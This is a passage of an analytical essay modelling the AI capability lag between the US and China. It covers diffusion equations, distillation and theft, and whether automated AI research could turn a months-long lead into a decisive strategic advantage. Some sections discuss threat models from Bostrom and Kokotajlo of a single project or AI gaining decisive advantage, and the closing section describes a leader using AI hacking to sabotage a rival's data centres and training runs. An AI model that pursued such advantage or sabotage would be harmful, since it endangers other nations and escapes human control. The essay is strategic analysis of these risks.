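Nelson and Phelps (*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, 1966) worked out this idea for a different gap, between the best technology that exists and the technology firms use. Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier, and Nelson and Phelps proposed that education speeds up diffusion. In their first model, practice trails the best technology by a fixed time that depends on education, as in F(t) = L(t − s). They found this unsatisfactory because firms should adopt new methods faster when they have more to gain from them. In their second model, practice improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best technology.

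The same equation can describe a follower that learns only from the leader. If it closes a share c of the remaining distance per year, then

dF/dt = c × (L − F).

Dividing by F gives the follower's growth rate, c × (R − 1), where R is the ratio L / F. Suppose the leader grows at a constant rate g. When R is large, the follower has a lot to learn and grows faster than the leader, so R falls. When R is small, the follower grows more slowly than the leader, so R rises. The ratio settles where the two growth rates are equal:

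R = 1 + g/c.

The lag is the time in which the leader grows by a factor of R, so it settles at

s = ln(1 + g/c) / g.

Both c and g are continuous rates. With c = 1, a follower would close 63 percent of its distance to a stationary leader in a year, because its progress slows as it has less left to learn. With g = 1, the leader's capability grows by a factor of 2.7 in a year.

If c = 1 and g = 1, the ratio settles at 2 and the lag at 0.69 years, or 8.3 months. If g is 3 instead, the ratio settles at 4 and the lag at 0.46 years, or 5.5 months. So when the leader speeds up, the lag shrinks by a third, and anyone who looked only at the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up, even though the leader has gone from twice the follower's capability to four times.

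We can also choose c to match the figures for AI. If the frontier doubles every four months and the lag is seven months, c must be about 0.88. The other rows of the table show what happens if the leader then doubles its pace or the follower learns half as fast.

| Frontier doubles every | c (per year) | Ratio | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.88 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 2 months | 0.88 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
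| 4 months | 0.44 | 5.7 | 10.1 |

Either change raises the ratio to 5.7, because the ratio depends only on g/c. But the lag falls to five months if the leader speeds up and rises to ten if the follower learns more slowly.

In Nelson and Phelps's model, c depends on education, and China has many people with the relevant education. Ostrovsky cites a Stanford analysis which found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025, had never left China to study or work. Many of the top AI researchers China produces still go to the United States, but the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

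### Do followers learn, or do both sides just buy chips at the same rate?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to test whether developers that fall behind catch up. For 12 developers, they compared the earlier gap between a developer and its best rival in a category, such as coding or creative writing, with how much the developer's next model improved in that category. Each extra 10 points of gap was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement. Part of this could be luck, since an unusually low score is usually followed by a more normal one, but their checks suggest that noise alone doesn't explain the pattern.

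So developers seem to improve most where they are furthest behind. That doesn't show that they learn from their rivals, because they might just work harder on their weak points. The study also doesn't compare countries, and its effect is measured in rating points per release, which can't be used to set c.

Raman and colleagues also found that the rating gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53 percent from July 2024 to September 2026. Under Nelson and Phelps's equation, that gap would have stayed constant if capability grew exponentially and ratings rose with its logarithm. Followers may have become better at learning, or the leaders' ratings may have risen more slowly. More developers also reached the top group, which would bring the tenth model closer to the first even if no follower shortened its lag.

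A lag can hold steady without any learning if both sides' resources grow at the same rate. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has about five times China's compute. It concludes that the gap is on track to stay the same size, since Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold advantage is a 12-month lead. But the AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind, because American companies divide their chips among many separate projects.

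This explanation is incomplete. By the AI Futures Project's own figures, OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute, while DeepSeek, one of its main Chinese rivals, has barely 1 percent. Better algorithms and learning from American models could make up for some of this gap.

Nelson and Phelps's equation predicts that the lag will shrink when the frontier speeds up. METR's doubling times have become shorter, and China's lag has fallen from the 14 months it took to surpass GPT-4 to between four and eight months in the estimates made in 2026. This is weak evidence for the equation, because Chinese companies also put more money and people into AI over those years, which could have shortened the lag even if the frontier had not sped up.

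### Catching a leader that has stopped

A follower that only learns from the leader never quite draws level, even if the leader stops, because it closes a share of an ever smaller distance. Gan adds research of the follower's own. In the simplest version of his model, the follower gains a fixed amount a each month from its own research, and diffusion closes a share d of the remaining gap G. If the leader halts, the gap therefore changes at the rate

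dG/dt = −(a + d × G).

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−d × t) − a/d.

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G₀ / a.

The quantity u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research.

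Before the halt, a follower that keeps pace with the leader moves at the speed a + d × G₀, so its lag is G₀ / (a + d × G₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

With hardly any diffusion, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is close to 1, so a follower six months behind needs about six months to catch up. For a six-month lag to take 12 months to close, u has to be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Diffusion then closes a share d of about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month.

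| Months since the leader halted | Gap left (percent of original) | Gap closed per month (percent of original) | Share of progress from diffusion (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower slows as it catches up because it has less left to learn from the leader. At its initial speed it would close the gap in six months, but by then almost a third of the gap remains and its speed has fallen by more than half. By the end it relies entirely on its own research and advances at a fifth of its initial speed.

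Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. He infers the importance of diffusion from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the lag is four to eight months. If a follower would take 12 months to catch a halted leader, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is eight, the share is about 45 percent. Nobody has observed the catch-up time for AI, so we can't choose between these estimates.

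Gan's capability scale also limits what we can do with the results. It runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower begins slightly below zero, so a ratio between the two sides' scores would be meaningless. We also can't infer how long a follower would take to make up a given difference in task horizon from the number of months it needs to cross part of this scale.

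### Why waiting makes catching up faster

Gan uses a fuller model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research, to study an agreement under which both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so each side's research capacity doubles every year. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If both sides first keep the agreement for a year, the follower needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7 months.

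The gap in capability is the same in all three cases, so the follower at first learns equally much from the leader in each, but its own research is twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Doubling a in the simple formula gives a similar catch-up time, about 8.2 months, as does quadrupling it, about 5.1 months.

A lag in months is particularly misleading when both sides pause. If the leader passed the follower's level six months before a year-long pause, the lag is 18 months when the pause ends, although an inspector who measured only the two sides' AI would find no change. The follower could also catch up in less time than before the pause.

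A follower that gets more chips during a race can likewise become able to catch up faster while its lag stays the same. Gan considers a follower that stays six months behind but relies more on its own research and less on diffusion. When diffusion's share of its initial progress falls from 81 to 41 percent, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6.

Such a change could come from American export policy. According to Ostrovsky, rules announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice as many chips as Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the imports, so it was unclear how many would arrive.

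### Could the leader slow down alone?

If followers depend heavily on the leader, the leader might be able to slow everyone down without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits on AI development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. *America First* comments on an open letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace frontier development. It points out that the same people sometimes argue both that China advances by copying public American models and that China might overtake the United States if American companies slowed down alone, although the two arguments are in tension.

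Gan's model shows when both can be true. The leader stays ahead for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example above, that is about a fifth of the leader's full speed. A leader that slowed to half speed would stay ahead, but the gap would shrink towards 37 percent of its original size, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards seven. The leader would then have much less time to react if the follower found a new source of progress.

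The conclusion reverses if diffusion matters less. If it supplies only 45 percent of the follower's progress, as a catch-up time of eight months implies, then the follower's own research runs at 55 percent of the leader's full speed, and a leader that slowed to half speed would eventually lose its lead. *America First* suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on public American ones. No reliable measurement currently exists, but one would be very useful to a government considering a unilateral slowdown.

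### Distillation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. (CISA is a US cybersecurity agency, unrelated to CAISI, which tests models.) The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They say it has significantly shortened development times and makes DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

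If the accusations are correct, a leader's capabilities can start spreading to followers very soon after a release. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that still ranked above K3 when K3 came out. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) says that by the middle of 2026, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro only in April.

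The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version of one of its models, but it can't have used it for the original R1.

Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the accusations as contested but thought the strategic implication was already important. The United States has concentrated on controlling the inputs to frontier AI, especially chips, and may now have to treat the outputs as a transfer of technology too.

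Distillation probably helps Chinese developers, but how many months it saves them is unknown. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect a larger gap without it, though this is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement. Distillation is unlikely to be the only reason the gap isn't larger, since Chinese developers also have strong research teams.

American companies can make distillation less useful. The agencies advise them to look for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that reach maximum use almost immediately. A company can then give suspected distillers shallower reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. But Chinese companies reportedly spread their requests over many providers, switch automatically when one blocks them, and test the quality of the answers to detect whether they have been weakened.

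Even a fairly successful defence would give the leader limited extra time. In Gan's fuller model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises it from 12 months to 13.5.

### Theft and published research

Theft is harder to assess because competent thieves hide it. The AI Futures Project considers it a serious risk, but bases this on an argument about incentives rather than a known case. Nelson and Phelps's equation gives a rough idea of how long the benefit of a single theft would last.

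Suppose a leader doubles its capability every four months and a follower with c = 0.88 normally trails it by seven months. If the follower steals and runs the leader's best model, it catches up, but it then has nothing to learn from the leader until the leader moves ahead again. The follower is 4.5 months behind six months after the theft, and 6.3 months behind after a year. To stay level by theft alone, it would have to steal every new model. A follower with good research of its own would keep the benefit for longer.

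Unlike theft, published research can help the leader as well as the follower. According to *America First*, Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models. American developers can also study China's open-weight models. Neither Nelson and Phelps nor Gan includes the leader learning from the follower. If this learning is substantial, some of the leader's speed depends on the follower, and cutting the two countries off from each other would slow both.

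Safety rules could also increase diffusion. The AI Futures Project proposes that American companies spend perhaps 25 percent of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Publication is meant to discourage companies from using this compute to make their models more capable, since every competitor would share the benefit. Any advances they made anyway would also reach China.

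### Paid access and Whitfill's argument

Chinese companies can also pay to use American models, even where the American companies forbid it. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, called transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. They also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Some of this access may make Chinese AI look better than it is. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude. If they did, some of those users were judging Claude. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro avoids this problem because CAISI ran the model itself.

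A company with access to a model can put it to work as well as learn from it. The agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write, analyse and improve its own software. In Gan's equation, this use counts as part of the follower's own research rather than diffusion, so its effect would not fade as the follower approached the leader.

Whitfill uses this possibility to argue against a lasting American lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, uses it to train GPT-7, and uses that to train GPT-8. A follower could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to train GPT-9. It would take the lead while spending far less than OpenAI, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically.

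The argument works better for costs than for the lead. OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else and can start on GPT-9 first. To overtake it, the follower would have to build an equivalent of GPT-9 faster with the same assistant, and training a frontier model also takes compute, of which Chinese developers have much less. In Gan's main calibration, the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Renting the leader's best model wouldn't remove that handicap, but it would prevent the leader from gaining a further advantage from better AI researchers.

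The usual reply to Whitfill is that the leader can keep its best model to itself. It could use GPT-8 internally and sell a weaker general model, a strong but narrow model, or only the products that GPT-8 makes. If AI research takes a lot of computing, the leader could also limit each customer's usage. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some models so that competitors can't train on it, although the agencies report that Chinese companies have ways of extracting such reasoning.

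In Nelson and Phelps's model, if the follower learns only from released models and the leader releases each one r months after finishing it, the follower's lag behind the leader's internal frontier is r months longer. A follower that is normally seven months behind would be ten months behind a leader that waited three months to release its models. With a doubling time of four months, the ratio between them would rise from 3.4 to 5.7.

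This would cost the leader sales, since its customers would be using older models too. The leader would still have to prevent theft and stop employees from taking knowledge of how the internal model works to a competitor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the policy was working, because a comparison of released models would still show a lag of seven months.

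## Testing whether automated AI research makes a small lag decisive

When AI does AI research, a developer improves faster the better its AI already is. The leader has the better AI, so it should improve faster and so make its AI better still. This feedback doesn't by itself lengthen the lag in time between the leader and its rivals. Many people conclude that it would make a lead of a few months unbeatable, and they may well be right about the gap in capability.

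### Why feedback alone leaves the lag unchanged

Suppose that each side's speed depends only on its own capability C, and in the same way for both:

dC/dt = f(C).

The function f can rise as steeply as we like. The time a developer needs to climb from level x to level y is then

time from x to y = ∫ dC / f(C), taken from x to y.

This formula has no term for the date or the developer, so if the leader took nine months to get from x to y, the follower will also take nine months. A follower that passes x six months after the leader will therefore pass y six months after the leader. Stronger feedback shortens the time from x to y for both developers but leaves the lag at six months.

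The ratio between the leader's capability L and the follower's capability F behaves differently. It grows at the leader's percentage growth rate minus the follower's:

growth rate of L/F = f(L)/L − f(F)/F.

Under exponential growth, the two terms are equal and the ratio stays fixed, as in the running example. If the percentage growth rate rises with capability, the leader's term is larger and the ratio rises. If the rate falls as capability increases, the ratio falls.

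A simple case of superexponential growth is L(t) = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower six months behind has F(t) = 1/(T − t + 6), with time in months, so the ratio is

L/F = 1 + 6/(T − t).

The table sets the leader's capability to 1 twelve months before T.

| Months before T | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's next doubling (months) | Lag (months) |
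|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.71 | 7 | 0.5 | 6 |

Over these 11 months, the leader's capability rises from one and a half times the follower's to seven times, although the follower's lag in time does not grow.

No real capability becomes infinite, so suppose progress stops at a ceiling of 48 on this scale. The leader reaches it about a week before T, when it has 25 times the follower's capability. Three months later it still has 13 times as much. The follower catches up six months after the leader reached the ceiling, and it stays below half the ceiling until the last week.

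The leader would therefore have about six months in which its AI was far better than anyone else's. After that, it would have no advantage in AI unless it had used those months to get something that lasts. The fielding delays discussed above would count against the same six months, so a plan that depends on new factories or satellites would probably take too long.

### What would change the lag

The lag shrinks rather than staying constant if research also gets faster for reasons unrelated to either side's AI, such as growing compute. The follower reaches each level later than the leader did, and by then both sides have more chips. Suppose that the amount of research each side can do doubles every year, as in Gan's model, and that the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months. The follower will then reach the level the leader attains a year from now 3.3 months after the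 leader does, and the level the leader attains two years from now 1.7 months after.

The lead in capability can stay the same even though the lag is shorter, because the follower still has to do the same amount of extra research to catch up but does it faster. If each unit of research raises capability by the same percentage, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's doesn't change.

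The lag grows if the leader is faster than the follower was, or will be, at the same level of capability. If the leader is k times as fast at every level,

new lag = old lag + (k − 1) × time the leader takes.

Suppose the leader is twice as fast as the follower and takes 12 months to cover some stretch of progress. The follower starts six months later and needs 24 months, so it finishes 18 months after the leader, triple its initial lag.

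Very fast progress limits this effect, because a speed advantage needs calendar time to widen the lag. If strong feedback cuts the leader's time for the same stretch from 12 months to one, and the follower needs two, the lag grows only from six months to seven.

More compute is the most likely reason for a leader to progress faster than a follower at the same level of capability. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has five times as much compute as China. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, the United States would be about 2.2 times as fast as China if its companies pooled their chips. Diffusion helps the follower, which can learn from the leader's models and progress faster than the leader did.

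### The argument from Bostrom to Amodei

In 2014 Bostrom compared the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He argued that if the takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish it before another project began its own. If it lasted many years, several projects could go through it at the same time. He thought either outcome was possible for a takeoff of intermediate length.

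The constant-lag result supports his comparison. If the lag is six months and takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes four months before the follower starts. If takeoff lasts five years, their takeoffs overlap for four and a half years.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He adopted AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that such an advantage would be possible under those conditions at 30 percent or more.

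Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier, as Germany in 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910. He divided those 30 years by 10 to 100 to get his range of 0.3 to 3 years for a decisive lead. He thought a project could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research.

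The comparison with 1910 leaves out what an army needs from the economy around it. Germany's 1939 army would have needed more fuel and steel than Europe could easily supply in 1910. An AI project with software ahead of its time would face the same problem, because it would still depend on present-day factories.

Christiano objected that AI projects pay for chips, energy, data and other companies' inventions by selling their own products, so a project that kept its best technology to itself would have less money and would fall behind those that traded. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could fund a secretive project for several years, and that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for one. They disagreed less about countries than about companies, since Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this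 could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up.

Kokotajlo later corrected this essay with his example of the two cars, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leading project makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research. Public research speeds up the project's rivals too, so its lead shrinks sharply in months even while it grows slightly in ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

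The correction matters less than it seems to, because he also thinks that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up. If progress becomes ten times faster for both sides, a three-year lead falls to 0.3 years, and the lead needed falls from 30 years to three. The leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs, so the shared speedup brings neither side closer to domination.

When acceleration comes from each side's own AI, the lag stays the same while the lead needed to be decisive gets shorter, so the leader comes closer to having a decisive lead. The argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on how much of the acceleration comes from each side's own AI. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough.

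Amodei made a stronger claim in January 2025, when he argued for controls on chip exports to China. He thought a temporary American lead might become a durable advantage, because AI systems can help make smarter ones. This feedback alone would not make the lead last, since China would go through the same takeoff some months later. His case therefore depends mainly on chip controls, which could let the United States progress faster than China at the same level of capability, so that the lag would grow.

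### How strong the feedback has to be

The ratio keeps growing only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether this would happen if AI automated all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, by which they mean everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data.

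Progress can slow down even while the workforce of AI researchers keeps doubling, if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as many papers as the last. In one illustration, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months.

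Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half, the next doubling is faster still, and in theory progress becomes infinite after eight months. Doublings get faster if the number of papers needed grows less than twofold from one to the next, and slower if it grows more than twofold.

Eth and Davidson summarise this in a number r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

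2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7 it takes 35 percent longer, with r = 1 equally long, and with r = 3 it takes 37 percent less time.

We can use Eth and Davidson's model to see how full automation of AI research changes a six-month lag. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and in their illustration the first doubling after AI takes over all the research takes one month. The table assumes that both sides have the same hardware, that the follower automates its research six months after the leader, and that neither side speeds up before it automates.

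| Returns to research (r) | Ratio when the leader automates | 6 months later | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | Leader at the ceiling | 1 | 1 |

With r = 3, all the doublings together take less than three months. The leader reaches the limit set by the hardware before the follower has automated any AI research, and the follower catches up less than nine months after the leader automates its own.

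Even when progress fizzles out, the ratio climbs from 2 to 14 within six months, because the leader has automated its research during that time and the follower has not. A leader could therefore gain a large temporary advantage without an intelligence explosion, although the advantage would soon begin to shrink. The jump would be smaller if automation came gradually, because the follower's partly automated research would already be speeding up.

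The ratios in the table compare how much thinking each side's AI can do on the same chips. A ratio of 14 is like having 14 times as many equally good researchers, but that may produce much less than 14 times as much progress on a weapon.

The evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to between 1 and 4, to allow for new capabilities and for gains that multiply one another. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains with growing computing power, which they wouldn't have in this scenario. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely", but their range also includes values well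 below 1, so progress could fizzle out instead.

### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers who share today's data centres might spend most of their time waiting for results. The economists' version of this objection treats the speed of software progress, Y, as the product of compute, K, and research work, W:

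Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × W^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits the other, and even unlimited research work can't raise the speed above K × 2^(−1/ρ). With today's compute as the unit (K = 1), the limits are as follows.

| ρ | Maximum speed (today = 1) | The most a six-month lag could be worth, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
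| −1 | 2 | 1 year of progress |
| −0.4 | 6 | 3 years |
| −0.2 | 32 | 16 years |
| −0.15 | 102 | 51 years |

Davidson discusses the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Epoch AI has used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing. Davidson expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He points out that the industrial estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The industrial estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

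Davidson's most interesting reply is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so researchers can now run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models than they could ten years ago. Davidson sees no sign that this has slowed algorithmic progress, which weakens the objection a sceptic could raise that only experiments of that size count.

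That reply is good but not conclusive. Researchers in those ten years kept moving to larger scales, where nobody had yet made the easiest improvements, and they could not have done this with fixed hardware. Direct measurement has not helped much so far. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research work can replace compute in AI laboratories. In a later paper with seven other economists, they call the findings inconclusive.

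Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion even with compute bottlenecks. By "software explosion" he means a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute, in less than a year and without new hardware. The estimate relies heavily on his judgment and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

A severe bottleneck would make automated research less explosive, but it could also make a lead last longer. In the formula, the maximum speed is proportional to K. Once both sides have more automated researchers than their chips can keep busy, a leader with twice the compute is twice as fast at every level. This is the case in which a six-month lag became 18 months. Someone who doubts that there will be an explosion can therefore still expect a leader with more chips to pull away, though more slowly.

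Training time could also slow progress, because new frontier models take months to train. If each generation took four months, a leader six months ahead would be only one or two generations ahead. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

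### What the measurements show so far

These models describe full automation, which no laboratory has reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback that already exists is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

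The calculation sets r, which is essentially the return to research, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It also uses Epoch AI's data, in which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the next doubling to come at least as fast, those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive, which requires a gain of roughly 15 percent per point.

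They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. To meet the condition over the same period, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

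Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. Research output should also rise by less than the engineers' own productivity, since much of research is spent waiting for experiments. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and AI now helps with research far more than it did in early 2025.

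The result also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list another recent estimate, from Epoch AI, that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual gain. Research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

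So the calculation gives only a weak reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration had begun by the summer of 2026. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

More direct measurements suggest that AI helps research, but unevenly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company moved from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying snippets, to agents writing whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from it. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because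 an agent can write many that nobody needs. The research decisions are better evidence, because choosing what to try is one of the tasks that sceptics expect people to keep doing.

AI agents looked weaker when METR tested them on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each further 1 percent speedup took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and The Decoder describes the agents' contributions so far as small. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a leader at the frontier faces the same difficulty.

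Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that saves apple pickers a great deal of work but can reach only the low fruit, leaving the higher branches to people. This would produce a spurt of progress rather than a lasting acceleration. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half. The leader gets this gain some months before the follower, and it never raises the ratio between them by more than a factor of two.

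A measured speedup alone isn't enough to tell a temporary spurt from the start of an explosion. METR found that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is consistent with either, and growing budgets may account for part of the speedup. In a lasting explosion, the pace would have to keep rising after spending levelled off, and spending hasn't levelled off yet.

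### What six months could be worth

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would lead software improvements alone to compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They give about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into one.

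If task horizons double every four months at the recent pace, a six-month lag is one and a half doublings, so the leader's task horizon is 2.8 times the follower's. At three times that pace, the lag is four and a half doublings, or a ratio of 23. At ten times the pace, it is 15 doublings, or a ratio of more than 30,000. If each doubling counts as a level, that equals the gap between level 15 and level 30 in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example. Based on Davidson and Houlden's guesses, there is about a one in five chance that a six-month lag would be that large for a while, if AI fully automates AI research and progress is spread evenly over the year.

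These ratios carry a trend far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it, so only their rough size means anything.

Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that under self-sustaining acceleration, small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large differences in power. But they think progress would probably accelerate first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and only later, if at all, in work that depends on judgment or on slow interaction with the physical world. A leader might then be far ahead in software but have little advantage in running an army or an economy.

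Other countries might also be late to notice the speedup. Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that companies might concentrate on automating their own research instead of selling products, so AI could advance rapidly before most of the world knew. A rival that saw only released models would still correctly measure a lag of six months, but it would badly underestimate the capability ratio.

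Breaking into computer systems is one of the skills most likely to benefit early from automated AI research, because an attacker can usually check at once whether an attack has worked. It is also the use of AI that can be fielded fastest. A leader with a brief but very large advantage in software could therefore hack the follower's systems to sabotage its data centres or corrupt its training runs. If that succeeded, the follower would no longer match the leader's progress after a constant delay, and a six-month lead could become much longer.

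## Testing whether economic feedback makes a lead permanent

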